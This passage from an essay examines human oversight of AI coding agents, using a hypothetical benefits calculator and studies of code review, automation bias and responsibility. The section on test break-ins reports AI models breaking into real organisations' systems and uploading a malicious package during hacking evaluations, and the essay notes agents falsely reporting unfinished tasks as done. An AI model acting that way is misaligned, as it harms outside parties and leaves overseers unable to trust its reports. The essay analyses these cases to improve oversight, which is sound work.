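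Differences between products also affect the total. Watanabe and colleagues analysed the same 33,596 pull requests and found that the median one from OpenAI's Codex closed after 0.02 hours, or 72 seconds. Projects merged 82.6% of Codex's pull requests. Nobody can review much code in 72 seconds, but the record would look the same whether or not the person who ran the agent had read the code before opening the pull request.

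Duma and colleagues had to treat every pull request without comments as unreviewed. An engineer who studied the code for two days and approved it silently would not count as a reviewer, but one who glanced at it and typed "LGTM" (looks good to me) would. If the city's reviewing agent left a comment and the engineer only clicked "approve", the calculator would count as reviewed by AI alone. That description would be fair, but the calculator would be counted the same way if the engineer had studied the code before silently approving it.

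The clearest difference is in how people took part. Review by people alone was about a third as common for agents' pull requests as for human-written ones in the same repositories. Commands to an agent, such as to fix a failing check, made up 25.9% of people's comments on agents' pull requests, compared with 1.6% on human-written ones. A person may give such a command after reading the code carefully, or because they saw a red warning on the screen. The researchers sorted the comments using text patterns, which were right for 96.5% of the 800 they checked by hand.

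These data come from the first seven months of 2025. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) has newer figures from a different dataset. The share of agents' merged pull requests that had no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, which is also the usual share for human-written ones.

More human review doesn't necessarily mean more independent review. Agarwal and colleagues found that the developer who had run the agent was the only person who examined the code in 40.1% of agents' pull requests. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. The city's engineer should count as an author, because someone who left the three-month rule out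 of the instructions because they had never heard of it won't notice that it is missing from the code.

### Whether reviewers grow careless

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used the 2025 data to follow 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests written by agents. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last tenth, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approvals of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The researchers think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which people who have seen many harmless changes stop looking closely.

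The fall in comments is weaker evidence for this than it seems. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to write, so comments would fall as approvals rose even if everyone kept reading every line. If the agents were improving, approvals should have risen anyway. Yu and colleagues reply that approvals followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the date, but each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate. They acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the code's quality, so their results are compatible with either carelessness or well-earned trust.

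Agarwal and colleagues point out that they found the opposite trend, towards more oversight. Both findings may be right, because one is about whether anybody reviewed the code and the other is about how people behaved when they did. A project's developers could review more of their agents' work while reading each piece less carefully.

### What reviewers say and what they do

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries for *Plausible Is Not Enough*. Each answered matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests, and 64.9% said they initially trusted the AI-written ones less. The survey also asked what most often satisfied them that they had checked enough. For AI-written code, 55.2% chose their own reasoning through the critical cases and 23.8% chose tests, compared with 28.5% and 41.0% for human-written code. 43.9% said they would block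 an AI-written change until someone had resolved the doubt if part of it remained uncertain and time was short, compared with 19.4% for a human-written change.

By these standards, the city's engineer was unusually easy to satisfy. Of the 158 respondents who explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve, 40.5% mentioned missing context, such as business rules that appear nowhere in the code. Missing context also led to the engineer's mistake.

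*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), by the same researchers, appears to use the same 239 people, so it adds detail but not a second sample. It distinguishes whether a change is correct from whether anyone can productively review it. A correct change may still lack reasons, evidence or a person who will answer questions about it, and the reviewer has to supply what is missing. Respondents were more willing to spend time on AI-written work if it had a limited scope, an explanation that fitted the project, checks beyond the automatic ones, and someone to maintain the code after it was merged.

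People who say they are careful may not be. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues, who asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed code revision labelled as the work of a person or of an AI system. The label had no statistically supported effect, but more complex code made developers more likely to accept a revision that was wrong. This is worrying because a second opinion should be most useful for complex code, and it suggests that some reviewers approve code they can't follow.

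Records of real conversations fall somewhere in between. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 conversations about particular pieces of code in 300 open-source projects, up to November 2025. People exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments when reviewing agents' code than people's. They may have been more careful, or the code may have needed more explaining. Only 6,519 of the conversations (2.3%) involved a person reviewing an agent's code. The study also leaves out anyone who approved without commenting, as the engineer seems to have done.

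### Deferring to a machine's verdict

Before reading any of the calculator's code, the engineer knew that the tests had passed and that the reviewing agent had approved it. Sterz and colleagues discuss automation bias, in which people use a machine's answer instead of looking for information themselves. This is especially likely when the machine is usually right, because it is then reasonable to focus on other things, but it causes harm on the rare occasions when the machine is wrong.

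*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) draws together several studies of the problem. Parasuraman and Manzey found the problem in experts as well as novices, and neither training nor instructions did much to remove it. In an experiment by Perry and colleagues with 47 participants, those who had an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. The assistant was far weaker than today's, so its mistakes may be out of date, but people probably still have too much confidence in code they write with an assistant.

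One remedy is to have people decide before they see the machine's answer. This has some support from the research Green cites and from work by Buçinca and colleagues, though Sterz and colleagues note that people like such systems less. For code review, the platform could hide the reviewing agent's verdict until the engineer has written down what the program does with an irregular income.

The other remedy is to have reviewers encounter faults more often. Ghanem writes that Parasuraman and Manzey's experts recovered their vigilance when the machine's reliability varied. Suppose one pull request in 200 contains a serious fault and an engineer reviews ten a week. The engineer will see one about every 20 weeks, and in between will learn that approving is always right. If the city planted one fault a week and removed it before release, refusing would become an ordinary part of the job.

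Planted faults would also show how far a reviewer's approval can be relied on. If an engineer caught nine out of ten planted programming errors but none of the planted errors in benefit rules, the city could rely on the engineer's approval of the code and ask someone else to approve the rules. Reviewers might resent the tests, particularly if managers used the scores to discipline them. The tests would then become another way to blame the person nearest to the failure instead of a way to improve review.

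Sterz and colleagues suggest that reviewers who expect to justify their decisions may pay more attention, but that reviewers who must file a report whenever they overrule the machine may stop overruling it. Asking for a short reason with every decision, including approvals, would avoid making refusal more work than approval.

### The hours a review takes

If a careful reviewer reads 200 to 400 lines an hour, a 5,000-line pull request takes 12.5 to 25 hours. In *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2026) asked 100 developers at five companies how long they spent on code review, and the median answer was about three hours a week. At that rate, one person would need about four to eight weeks to review a pull request that an agent might write in an afternoon.

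The calculator's 2,300 lines would take roughly 6 to 11.5 hours to review at the same rate. Two days free of other work would have been enough for the code, with some time left for the regulations. But an engineer with three hours a week would have needed two to four weeks, and could have approved it sooner only by skimming.

The reading speed here is an assumption, and actual speeds vary a great deal. A reviewer can skim routine code but may spend an hour on ten lines that decide who gets paid. Still, at no plausible speed could a few people read everything that a large team of agents can write. In the survey by Dorner and colleagues, 47% of developers expected to spend more time on review in five years and 23% expected to spend less. Even if all of them doubled their review time, they would not keep up with agents that wrote ten times as much code.

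Agarwal and colleagues studied how this pressure affects reviewers. They collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, used a language model to label the claims in a sample of 3,100, and then mapped 26 factors and 67 links between them, largely by hand. In these accounts, people with too much to review start to skim and lose the motivation to review well. Tidy code makes them less suspicious. When nobody can tell them what the code was for, they have to work that out before they can judge it. Skimming also leaves them with a poorer understanding of the system, which makes the next review harder.

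This is a theory of what might be happening, offered for others to test. Some of the documents may be AI-written, and others come from companies that sell review tools. But it is plausible that shallow review leads to shallower review, and this loop would explain how a team could cope for a year and then find that nobody could review the system properly.

### Choosing what to read

If a city's staff can't read every change to its systems, they can read a sample. Suppose there are 3,000 changes a year and staff study 300 of them, chosen at random. If they find no serious faults, and would have noticed any that were there, the city can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the changes contain a serious fault. That is valuable information about quality, but nobody has judged the other 2,700 changes. Any particular change, such as the one with the twelve-month average, had a one in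 ten chance of being read.

Sampling by risk preserves more human judgement, because people read the changes with the most serious consequences and leave routine ones to automatic checks. Practitioners disagree about whether review rules slow a team down. Agarwal and colleagues propose that requiring a person to approve every change adds delay, while requiring approval only for important changes can save time.

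Deciding which changes are important is difficult. Sorting them by effect would be better than sorting by length, which would put an edit to a single number near the bottom even if that number were the averaging period. A computer could run the old and new versions on last month's claims and send the policy lead every change that altered a payment. For a new calculator, the city could compare the results with payments that caseworkers had already worked out. The policy lead would then have seen a list of claimants with uneven incomes whose payments were wrong, and would hardly have needed to look at the code.

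This method depends on which claims are available. If nobody in last month's data had recently lost work, the twelve-month average would have made very little difference, and the change would have looked routine.

### Smaller changes

A team can also have its agents submit less at a time. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 57.7% of respondents said the size of an AI-written change affected how much they trusted it, compared with 45.0% for human-written changes. The city could have received the calculator as ten pull requests of about 230 lines each, and an engineer could have read each one in 35 to 70 minutes.

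Dividing the work into smaller pull requests would not change the total reading time, so it does nothing about the shortage of reviewers. It helps because a person can keep 230 lines in mind, and because each pull request needs a title. The title "Average irregular income over twelve months" would have drawn the engineer's attention to that choice, and the engineer might then have asked the policy lead. Dividing the work preserves human judgement, provided the reviewer knows the rules or whom to ask.

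Reviewing a program in small pieces has two drawbacks. Each piece may be correct while the combination is wrong, for instance if one part produces weekly incomes and another expects monthly ones, so somebody still has to review the whole. Ten small approvals are also more repetitive than one large one, and if Yu and colleagues are right about habituation, the tenth may get less attention than the first.

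### Tests from another source

Another author might not have made the agent's assumption about twelve months when writing the tests. Whether such tests preserve human judgement depends on who decided the right answers. If the policy lead works out that a particular claimant should get £650, the test contains a judgement by somebody who can defend it. If a second agent works out the figures from the regulations, the tests may be just as accurate and will probably cover far more claimants. However, they improve only the quality of the program. A sensible city would use both, for example by having an agent write a thousand tests and asking the policy lead to work through a dozen of them, including a few where the agent had found the rules unclear.

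Tools that don't use a language model can provide another kind of independence. A program that checks for unsafe uses of memory, for example, doesn't judge code by how code usually looks, so it won't share an agent's habits. As Ghanem points out, such tools check only the properties they were designed to check, and they miss faults that depend on what the program is for. A general-purpose tool would not flag a division by twelve, for example.

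### AI reviewers and shared mistakes

A reviewing agent can read 5,000 lines in minutes and doesn't get bored, but it protects claimants only as far as it notices the writing agent's mistakes. Two checks that each miss few faults can together be much less safe than they appear if they miss the same ones.

Ghanem expresses this with a formula adapted from earlier work on software reliability. Let *b* be the probability that the builder makes an error in a given situation, and *t* the probability that the reviewer misses it. The probability that a fault gets past both is

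average of *b* × average of *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*.

The covariance measures how much the two probabilities rise and fall together. If they are unrelated, it is zero and multiplication gives the right answer.

Suppose a calculator applies 100 rules, ten of which are hard. The agent gets each hard rule wrong half the time and the others always right. The reviewer misses half the errors in the same ten rules and would miss none elsewhere. Each calculator then has an average of 2.5 undetected faults (10 × ½ × ½). Averaged over all 100 rules, the agent and the reviewer each have a failure rate of 5%. Multiplying those averages gives 0.25% per rule, or one undetected fault for every four calculators, which is a tenth of the true figure.

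Programs written by agents tend to fail on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had agents write 48 programs to the same specification and ran them on a million random inputs. The average program failed on about 387. When they combined programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average fell to about 131. This is a worthwhile improvement, but if three programs with the average failure rate had failed independently, at least two would have been wrong together less than once in the million inputs. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

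The city's instructions didn't mention the averaging period. Three agents might all have chosen twelve months, and a vote would then have confirmed the mistake. If one of them had chosen three months, a vote would have discarded the only correct answer. Voting can improve quality while hiding that there was a choice. It would be better to report any disagreement to the policy lead as a question, so that a person can judge it.

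Using a different company's model as the reviewer should help, but it is only weak evidence that the review is independent. Ghanem notes that companies train their models on much of the same public code, and he cites research by Goel and colleagues in which models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable. Many projects have not taken even this precaution. In the data collected by Zhong and colleagues, an agent reviewed an agent's code in 928 conversations, and in 872 of them it was reviewing its own work.

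A city could measure independence directly. Ghanem proposes dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the builder's own errors by its miss rate on errors from an unrelated source. Suppose a reviewing agent misses 20% of the faults that the policy lead plants but 60% of those the writing agent made. The ratio is three, so the reviewer is three times as likely to miss the faults it is there to catch as the planted ones. A ratio of one would indicate independence. The city would have to repeat the measurement whenever either model changed, and the calculation would leave out any of the writing agent's errors that nobody had found.

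Evidence about AI reviewers in real projects is mixed and already old. Zhong and colleagues found that projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI reviewers and 56.5% of those made by people. The low rate may mean the AI reviewers' suggestions were poor, or that busy people ignored them. More than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments were about improving code or finding defects, while people also asked why the code was written as it was. Such a question might have exposed the twelve-month average.

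*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' pull requests that had received comments but no formal decision. Projects merged 45.2% of the 281 that only AI had reviewed and 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had reviewed. The researchers suspect that unhelpful AI comments led projects to abandon work, and found that most of the comments on abandoned pull requests contained little of importance. But they didn't examine the comments on merged ones, which may have been no better. A lower merge rate also doesn't necessarily mean the reviewer is worse, since a good reviewer will sometimes persuade a project to drop bad code.

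Both studies used data from 2025, and AI reviewers have improved since. Suppose the city had given a current AI reviewer the benefit regulations, and it had caught that the twelve-month average was wrong. Claimants would have received the right amount, which matters more to them than who noticed the error. But the engineer still could not have explained the averaging period, and nobody at the city would have judged whether the agent had read the regulations correctly. An AI reviewer can therefore greatly improve a system without anyone at the city understanding it any better.

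This leads to the best objection to keeping people in review. If AI reviewers become more accurate than people, a human reviewer who overrules them will sometimes make the program worse, and Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people do override accurate systems. One answer is to let the policy lead stop a release that the reviewing agent had passed, but require a colleague's agreement to release code the agent had objected to. An unnecessary refusal would delay the city's work and might make claimants wait longer for a correction, but one person's bad judgement could not let a fault the agent had caught affect payments.

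## Oversight set before the agent acts

The agent has already made its choices by the time anyone refuses a merge. The city could also have told it beforehand which choices it was free to make and which it had to bring to a person. Baum and colleagues argue that people who use agents need to give such instructions as well as check the results. Reactive oversight means checking or stopping what an agent does, either as it acts or afterward. Anticipatory oversight means setting the purposes, limits and escalation conditions under which an agent acts, then revising them after inspecting the results. The account is about agents at work, such as an assistant that answers email, and only part of it applies to software that an agent has finished.

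### Why watching an agent is not enough

Baum and colleagues imagine the leader of a research group whose agent sorts her email, drafts replies and declines meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. Approving every action would take up the time she hoped to save, but if she reads only a periodic summary, she may learn of a problem too late to prevent it.

Some problems appear only across several actions. The agent may have a good reason for declining each meeting, such as a taken slot or a minor topic. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week the agent turns away mostly students, even though the group lead considers supervising them one of her main duties. Similarly, the agent might send an unpublished manuscript to six people, each with a plausible reason to see it, and the confidential work ends up circulating widely.

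She could compromise by requiring her approval only for refusals that go to students. But she would have to tell the agent this in advance, which is part of anticipatory oversight. Those instructions determine when she checks the agent's work, so the two kinds of oversight depend on each other.

The idea has a precedent in engineering. Thomas Sheridan, who studied how people supervise automated machinery, divided the job into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. As machines do more by themselves, people find it harder to monitor them well, so more of the supervisor's work has to come before and after the run. Managers also set goals for their staff and later assess the results. But a new employee picks up unwritten expectations from colleagues, and a manager can find out in conversation whether the employee understands why something matters.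 Baum and colleagues think neither is reliably true of an agent, so the principal has to write those expectations down. A current agent can draw on a lot of general knowledge about how offices work, but someone has to tell it that this group lead puts students first.

### Near and remote reasons

General expectations are usually the ones that most need writing down. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, order reasons by how closely they bear on what a system does. The intention to brake now is a near reason, the plan to get home safely is more remote, and a traffic law is more remote still. Remote reasons are usually more general, and they affect behaviour through nearer ones. For example, a driver turns right to leave the motorway, and leaves the motorway to get home.

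A system can respond well to a person's near reasons but not to remote ones. In 2016 a Tesla on "Autopilot" drove into a lorry crossing the road, and the Tesla's driver died. The car would have slowed if he had pressed the brake, so it responded to his near reasons. But it did not respond to a more remote one, his intention to arrive safely. It did not detect the lorry, and it did not slow down and pull over when he failed to react to its warnings. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that designing a car to respond to the wheel and the pedals does not put it under meaningful human control.

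The instructions for the benefit calculator described what the program should do, and the agent wrote a program that did it. The instructions left out a remote reason for the program: a household whose wages have just fallen needs help with the rent soon. The policy lead knew this and would have thought it too obvious to mention.

Roles help settle whose remote reasons an agent should follow. Veluwenkamp worried that good reasons may belong to everyone, in which case tracking them can't show who is responsible. Baum and colleagues reply that reasons enter the instructions through the principal's role. Anyone might want claimants to get the right amount, but the policy lead has a duty to see that they do. The reply is good, but it means that the role identifies the responsible person and tracking adds very little.

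### Instructions for the benefit calculator

Baum and colleagues call the written instructions a normative agenda and expect them to cover purposes, authorisation limits, considerations and escalation triggers. The considerations are the values and commitments an agent should weigh when no rule settles a case. The city could have given the following instructions to the agent that built the calculator.

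| Part | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Calculate housing benefit as the city's regulations require. Correct payments matter more than finishing early. |
| Authorisation limits | You may read the regulations and use invented claims. Do not open real claimants' records, change the payment system or release anything. |
| Considerations | People whose income has just fallen can least afford an underpayment. Steady payments are desirable, but not if they delay help to someone who has lost work. |
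| Escalation triggers | Stop and ask the policy lead if the regulations leave open a choice that changes any payment, or if they conflict with these instructions. List every number in the code that comes from neither. |

These instructions don't mention averaging or three months, so someone who had never thought about either could have written them. An agent following them would have looked for a rule on irregular income and found it. If it had missed the rule, it would have had to ask the policy lead or add the number twelve to its list.

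The considerations include reasons because no list of rules covers every exception. The group lead's agent may normally decline unexpected requests from journalists, but it shouldn't decline one from an old collaborator who is writing for a newspaper. Reasons also carry a risk because they leave more to the agent's judgement. If the city had written only that steady payments are desirable, the agent could have used that to justify twelve months.

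After each run, the principal compares what the agent did with the instructions and revises them. She may discover expectations she had never stated, as the group lead would on seeing how many students the agent had turned away. She may also find choices the instructions left open, and people affected by the agent's work may object to something she hadn't considered. If the agent had interrupted the policy lead forty times about the layout of letters, the city could have narrowed the trigger for interruptions.

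All this requires tools that can act on reasons as well as fixed rules, leave records a person can realistically read, and apply revisions promptly. Baum and colleagues say people should postpone using any high-risk agent that can't meet these demands, and they doubt that current agents meet them. Taken literally, their advice would rule out many agents already in use.

### The argument that the principal must answer

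The account also says who is responsible when something goes wrong. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People's roles give them duties to guard against harms that their activities may cause. A driver must guard against collisions, and a surgeon against injuring patients.
2. A principal's instructions to an agent express what her role requires her to protect.
3. When she acts through an agent, she guards against harm by setting these instructions, monitoring how they work and revising them.
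4. What people must answer for after a harm depends on what they had a duty to guard against.
5. The principal must therefore answer for harms that fall within her role, even if she was not at fault.

Baum and colleagues hold a stronger version of the third premise, that the principal's role requires nothing more of her than this. They count the decision whether to use the agent at all as part of it. Their version seems too strong, because a benefits office should also have a quick appeals process and emergency money for people it has underpaid, and neither is an instruction to an agent. But the conclusion requires only a duty to guard against the harm and an account of why someone who fulfilled that duty should still have to answer for the harm.

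Kiener supplies that account, which he calls strict moral answerability. A person must answer for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. His main example, borrowed from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a careful lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but it would be appalling if he told the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an explanation, which may be only that he took every care and could not stop in time. They are entitled to hear this from him even if they already know it.

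The argument builds on an idea of the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a father has a reason to take his children to the beach today but can't, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow. Similarly, the driver had a reason to avoid hitting anyone, and after the accident the next best thing includes answering to the parents. Unlike strict liability in law, strict answerability lets him avoid blame by showing that he was careful.

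Kiener offers this as the best explanation of such cases and doesn't claim to have proved it. The parents can ask the driver how fast he was going and when he last checked his brakes, and they have no such claim on a witness. This counts against the alternative explanation that the driver owes them only the kindness any witness would.

### Was there any chance to act differently?

The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable. In his view, people answer for what reflects their judgement, and a driver who did everything right has nothing to reconsider. He also argues that people are answerable only if they had the opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did. If nobody could have foreseen the child running out, the driver had no such opportunity.

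Kiener agrees that answerability requires an opportunity, but says the driver had one earlier. According to Baum and colleagues, Kiener argues that Shoemaker considers only the chance to prevent this particular harm and overlooks the chance to take precautions against similar harms. The driver was already responding to the reasons against hitting pedestrians when he checked his brakes that morning. A principal has the same chance to take precautions whenever she writes or revises an agent's instructions.

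Shoemaker could object that this reply makes the driver answerable for his precautions and not for the death. The reply doesn't fully answer that objection. It shows that questioning the driver is fair, because he had a chance to reduce the risk, but the parents' right to question him still has to come from the harm itself. The dispute matters less for a benefits office, which owes claimants explanations anyway, than for a private person whose email agent has offended a stranger.

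The policy lead's responsibility also depends on how broadly one describes the kind of harm she must guard against. If her duty covered all harm to claimants, she would have to answer for almost anything. Her role sensibly limits that duty, so it covers wrong payments but not a claimant's fall on the town hall steps.

### Who answers for what

Suppose the city had used the instructions in the table, the policy lead had checked some trial payments, and the calculator had correctly averaged income over three months. A bank then mistakenly records two of a claimant's wage payments in the same month, and she receives too little. If nobody could reasonably have expected this, nobody is to blame, but the city still has to explain the mistake to her and put it right.

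In the original case the instructions were inadequate and nobody compared the results with the regulations. The city must answer here too, but its staff may also be to blame, depending on what might excuse them, such as how much time the engineer had.

The agent can also fail. Suppose it had received the instructions in the table, chosen twelve months anyway and reported that it had found no open questions. This is realistic, since Baum and colleagues cite a live test in which agents reported finishing tasks that they hadn't finished. The vendor would have to answer for an agent that ignored a clear instruction, and so would the city, because it released the calculator.

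Each would have to answer for all of the harm. Kiener, following the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, rejects the idea that responsibility is like a pie, with smaller slices when more people share it. In one of his examples, Carol's software speeds up a car because it mistakes a gap in the fog for clear weather, and the car skids because its owner, Dan, has fitted tyres with less grip. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan must each answer for the whole crash, because one person's contribution doesn't excuse the other. A larger contribution may give someone a stronger duty to answer, or make it reasonable to ask them first.

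If the claimant lost £1,575, the city and the vendor shouldn't each pay her the full amount. But she can reasonably want the vendor to explain fully why the agent ignored its instructions and the city to explain fully why nobody noticed, because neither can explain the other's part.

With so many answerable people, it may be impractical to question all of them and arbitrary to pick a few. Kiener suggests that one of them can solve this by volunteering to take responsibility. Since the volunteer was already answerable, others do them no injustice by turning to them first. Kiener (2025) develops the idea in a book on strict answerability. At the city, the head of the benefits service could promise to answer every underpaid claimant and to get explanations from the engineer and the vendor. The volunteer should be senior, since a junior employee who "volunteered" would probably just be taking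 the blame for their managers.

### Break-ins during tests at Anthropic

A real case shows how far this scheme helps. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. Anthropic had disclosed three of them in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each test, a model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target's computer. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work, far more than anyone would want to watch step by step.

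An outside partner had built all the tests, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) places the misconfiguration in the partner's test environment. TechSpot reports that it resulted from a misunderstanding involving Anthropic. The partner is responsible for the environment it supplied, and Anthropic is responsible for running models there without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. Running without them is standard in such tests, but it makes checking that the models are offline more important.

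The instructions were also inadequate. According to Anthropic, none of the prompts stated which systems the exercise covered. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers reran parts of the test with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so an explicit limit would probably have helped. In another incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. It needed a way to hand the work back to a person. People set limits in advance partly in case another precaution fails. The exercise was supposed to run without internet access, but that precaution failed, so the prompts still needed to list the permitted systems.

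Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and better instructions might not have prevented it. Clearer evidence that it was on the real internet made little difference to its behaviour unless the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two later models. This is a failure of the tool, and a city using such a tool could demand an explanation from the vendor. Anthropic was both the user and the maker of the model, so it is responsible in both roles.

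Anthropic's inspection was late and at first incomplete. The company searched about 141,000 records of test runs before its July announcement but missed some that also involved internet access. In August it found the fourth incident, which dated from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic's explanation changed too. In July it treated the incidents as closer to operational failures and said the models appeared to have believed their targets were part of a simulation. In September it said the models' reasoning had been biased and their actions reckless, and that it should not have made such strong claims about their beliefs based on what they had said. The first explanation may have been sincere, but Anthropic owed a correct one to the organisations whose systems the models entered. It says it has notified all of them and has agreed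 to an independent investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. That investigation is valuable because a company examining its own conduct and product has an interest in the result.

The scheme helps separate these duties and explains why the partner's mistake doesn't make Anthropic any less answerable, but it doesn't identify which person at Anthropic should answer. Baum and colleagues explicitly exclude cases with several principals and cases in which the principal is an institution. This case has both features, as does the housing case if the city counts as the principal. An institution has to assign each duty to a named role before using the scheme.

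### Control that exists only on paper

A city could write good instructions, file them and never look at the results. Baum and colleagues admit that documents and inspection schedules can create an illusion of control. They cite *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that human involvement can make decisions seem legitimate when nobody really controlled them. That study asked 12 people with experience of marking student work to oversee an AI marking system, then design a better screen for the job. It didn't test whether human involvement makes decisions seem legitimate.

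In the study by Faas and colleagues, participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Most began by re-marking everything themselves but soon realised this was impossible, and many were unsure what their role was. Two of the four groups designed a screen without a button for accepting or rejecting each answer, because they didn't want to slip back into marking. A university could have truthfully reported that an experienced person had overseen the marks, even though that person had no clear idea what overseeing them meant. The study had only 12 participants and used a short exercise, so it can't show how common this is.

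An outsider can look for signs of the illusion by asking when the instructions last changed and why. If a city's agents have worked for two years without raising a question or prompting a revision, probably nobody is inspecting the results. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that an official can keep formal authority while their judgement weakens, and that it matters most whether the person subject to a decision can understand and question it. A claimant who can get the policy lead to recalculate her benefit has some protection even if the city's paperwork is poor.

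### Luck, effort and unforeseen choices

Strict answerability makes some people answer for bad luck. Two cities could use identical instructions with equal care, and only one might have a claimant whose bank makes the harmful error. Only that city would have to explain itself. This would be unfair if answering were a punishment, but neither city deserves more blame than the other, and explaining is a much smaller burden on the unlucky city than the error was on the claimant.

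Setting and revising instructions is a more serious burden. Some participants in the marking study felt so responsible for errors that they were willing to finish checking in their free time. A policy lead who has to write instructions, answer an agent's questions and inspect its work needs paid hours for all of it. She may also have to follow a data policy or a budget that she did not choose. Baum and colleagues accept that their scheme will fail without institutional support. If the city's managers refuse her the time, they should be held accountable along with her.

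Unforeseen choices are harder to deal with. Even in better instructions, the policy lead could leave out another rule by taking it for granted. The escalation trigger in the table reduces this risk because it applies to any choice that changes a payment. But it works only if the agent notices that it is making a choice, and an agent that treats twelve months as the normal period for calculating income might not. Requiring a list of unexplained numbers is more reliable because another program could check the list against the code, although some choices don't involve numbers. When everyone misses a choice, strict answerability ensures that the claimant has someone to question, but only after she has lost the money.

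The claimant may also want more than an answer. Kiener argues that once a society has a fair and workable practice of answering for harm, it is unclear why it would still need blame, except where an inquiry finds someone at fault. This seems right for the bank's error, because there is nothing to blame the city for. In the original case, if an official had explained that nobody had compared the program with the regulations, the claimant would have had good reason to blame someone. If the city then did nothing further, she could fairly conclude that answering had become a way for it to avoid consequences. Whether real victims would be satisfied with an answer is an empirical question.

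### From the agent to the program it leaves behind

The agent that built the calculator was running until it finished the job, so everything in the table could have applied to it. Kiener's condition applies to the finished program even more directly, because it doesn't mention AI. The city contributed to the underpayments by releasing the calculator, and it had a duty to pay people correctly. It would have to answer for them regardless of whether a clerk, a contractor or an agent had written the code. The duty also remains when people change jobs. A new policy lead who keeps the calculator running contributes to every payment it makes from then on.

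The case against relying on reactive oversight is much weaker for finished software, because the city can delay release for a week and still save months of programming. So even if the city gave the agent good instructions, it should have someone check the calculator before releasing it.

Revising the instructions also has less effect. If the group lead tells her agent to put students first, it can do so in its next email, but new instructions to the city's agent don't change a calculator already in use. Inspection has to continue as long as people depend on the program, and it has to cover the payments as well as the agent's log.

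A finished program also can't refer an unusual case to a person unless someone has programmed it to. The city could have told the agent to make the calculator send a claim to a caseworker whenever the latest month's income was less than half the average the calculator was using. The claimant earned £600 in her latest month, less than half the calculator's average of £1,275, so her claim would have gone to someone who knew the three-month rule.

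## What contracts and law require

The city would have had to spend time and money on better instructions, a full log and a check by the policy lead. Organisations often skip such work unless a contract or law requires it. The city's lawyers would probably start with the contract the city accepted when it rented the agent.

### Terms of service

Treude analysed 14 contractual documents, mostly terms of service, that govern nine AI coding tools. Two researchers independently read the versions online in February 2026 and sorted the clauses by subject: who owns the inputs and outputs, who is responsible when something goes wrong, what the provider may do with the data, and whether the wording anticipates automated use. They then compared the providers, discussing unclear clauses until they agreed. The analysis covers the wording of the clauses, some of which a court might refuse to enforce.

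All nine providers give users rights in the output and make them responsible for it. OpenAI tells users that they "own the Output" and that they must evaluate its accuracy, using human review where appropriate. GitHub makes users of its Copilot tool responsible for ensuring that its suggestions break no law. This responsibility can be expensive, even though the rights may be worth little. A provider can transfer only the rights it has, and code written from prompts may have no copyright.

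The providers differ more over who pays when something goes wrong. Some require an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses.

| Provider | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|
| Replit | The user covers any loss Replit suffers because of their use of the platform |
| JetBrains | The user covers claims about their inputs and outputs |
| Cursor | The user covers claims that arise from unauthorised use, breaches of law or material they submitted |
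| OpenAI | The company covers some claims about output for business customers, but not if they disabled or ignored relevant safety features |
| Anthropic | The company's total liability cannot exceed what the user paid or $100, whichever is greater |

If the calculator underpaid 400 claimants by £1,575 each, the total loss would be £630,000. If the city had paid the vendor £5,000 under a contract that capped liability at the fees, it could recover less than 1% of that loss. The Anthropic cap comes from its consumer terms, and a city would normally negotiate a business contract, perhaps with a higher limit. Because such contracts bind only the vendor and its customer, they generally don't limit what the claimant can seek from either.

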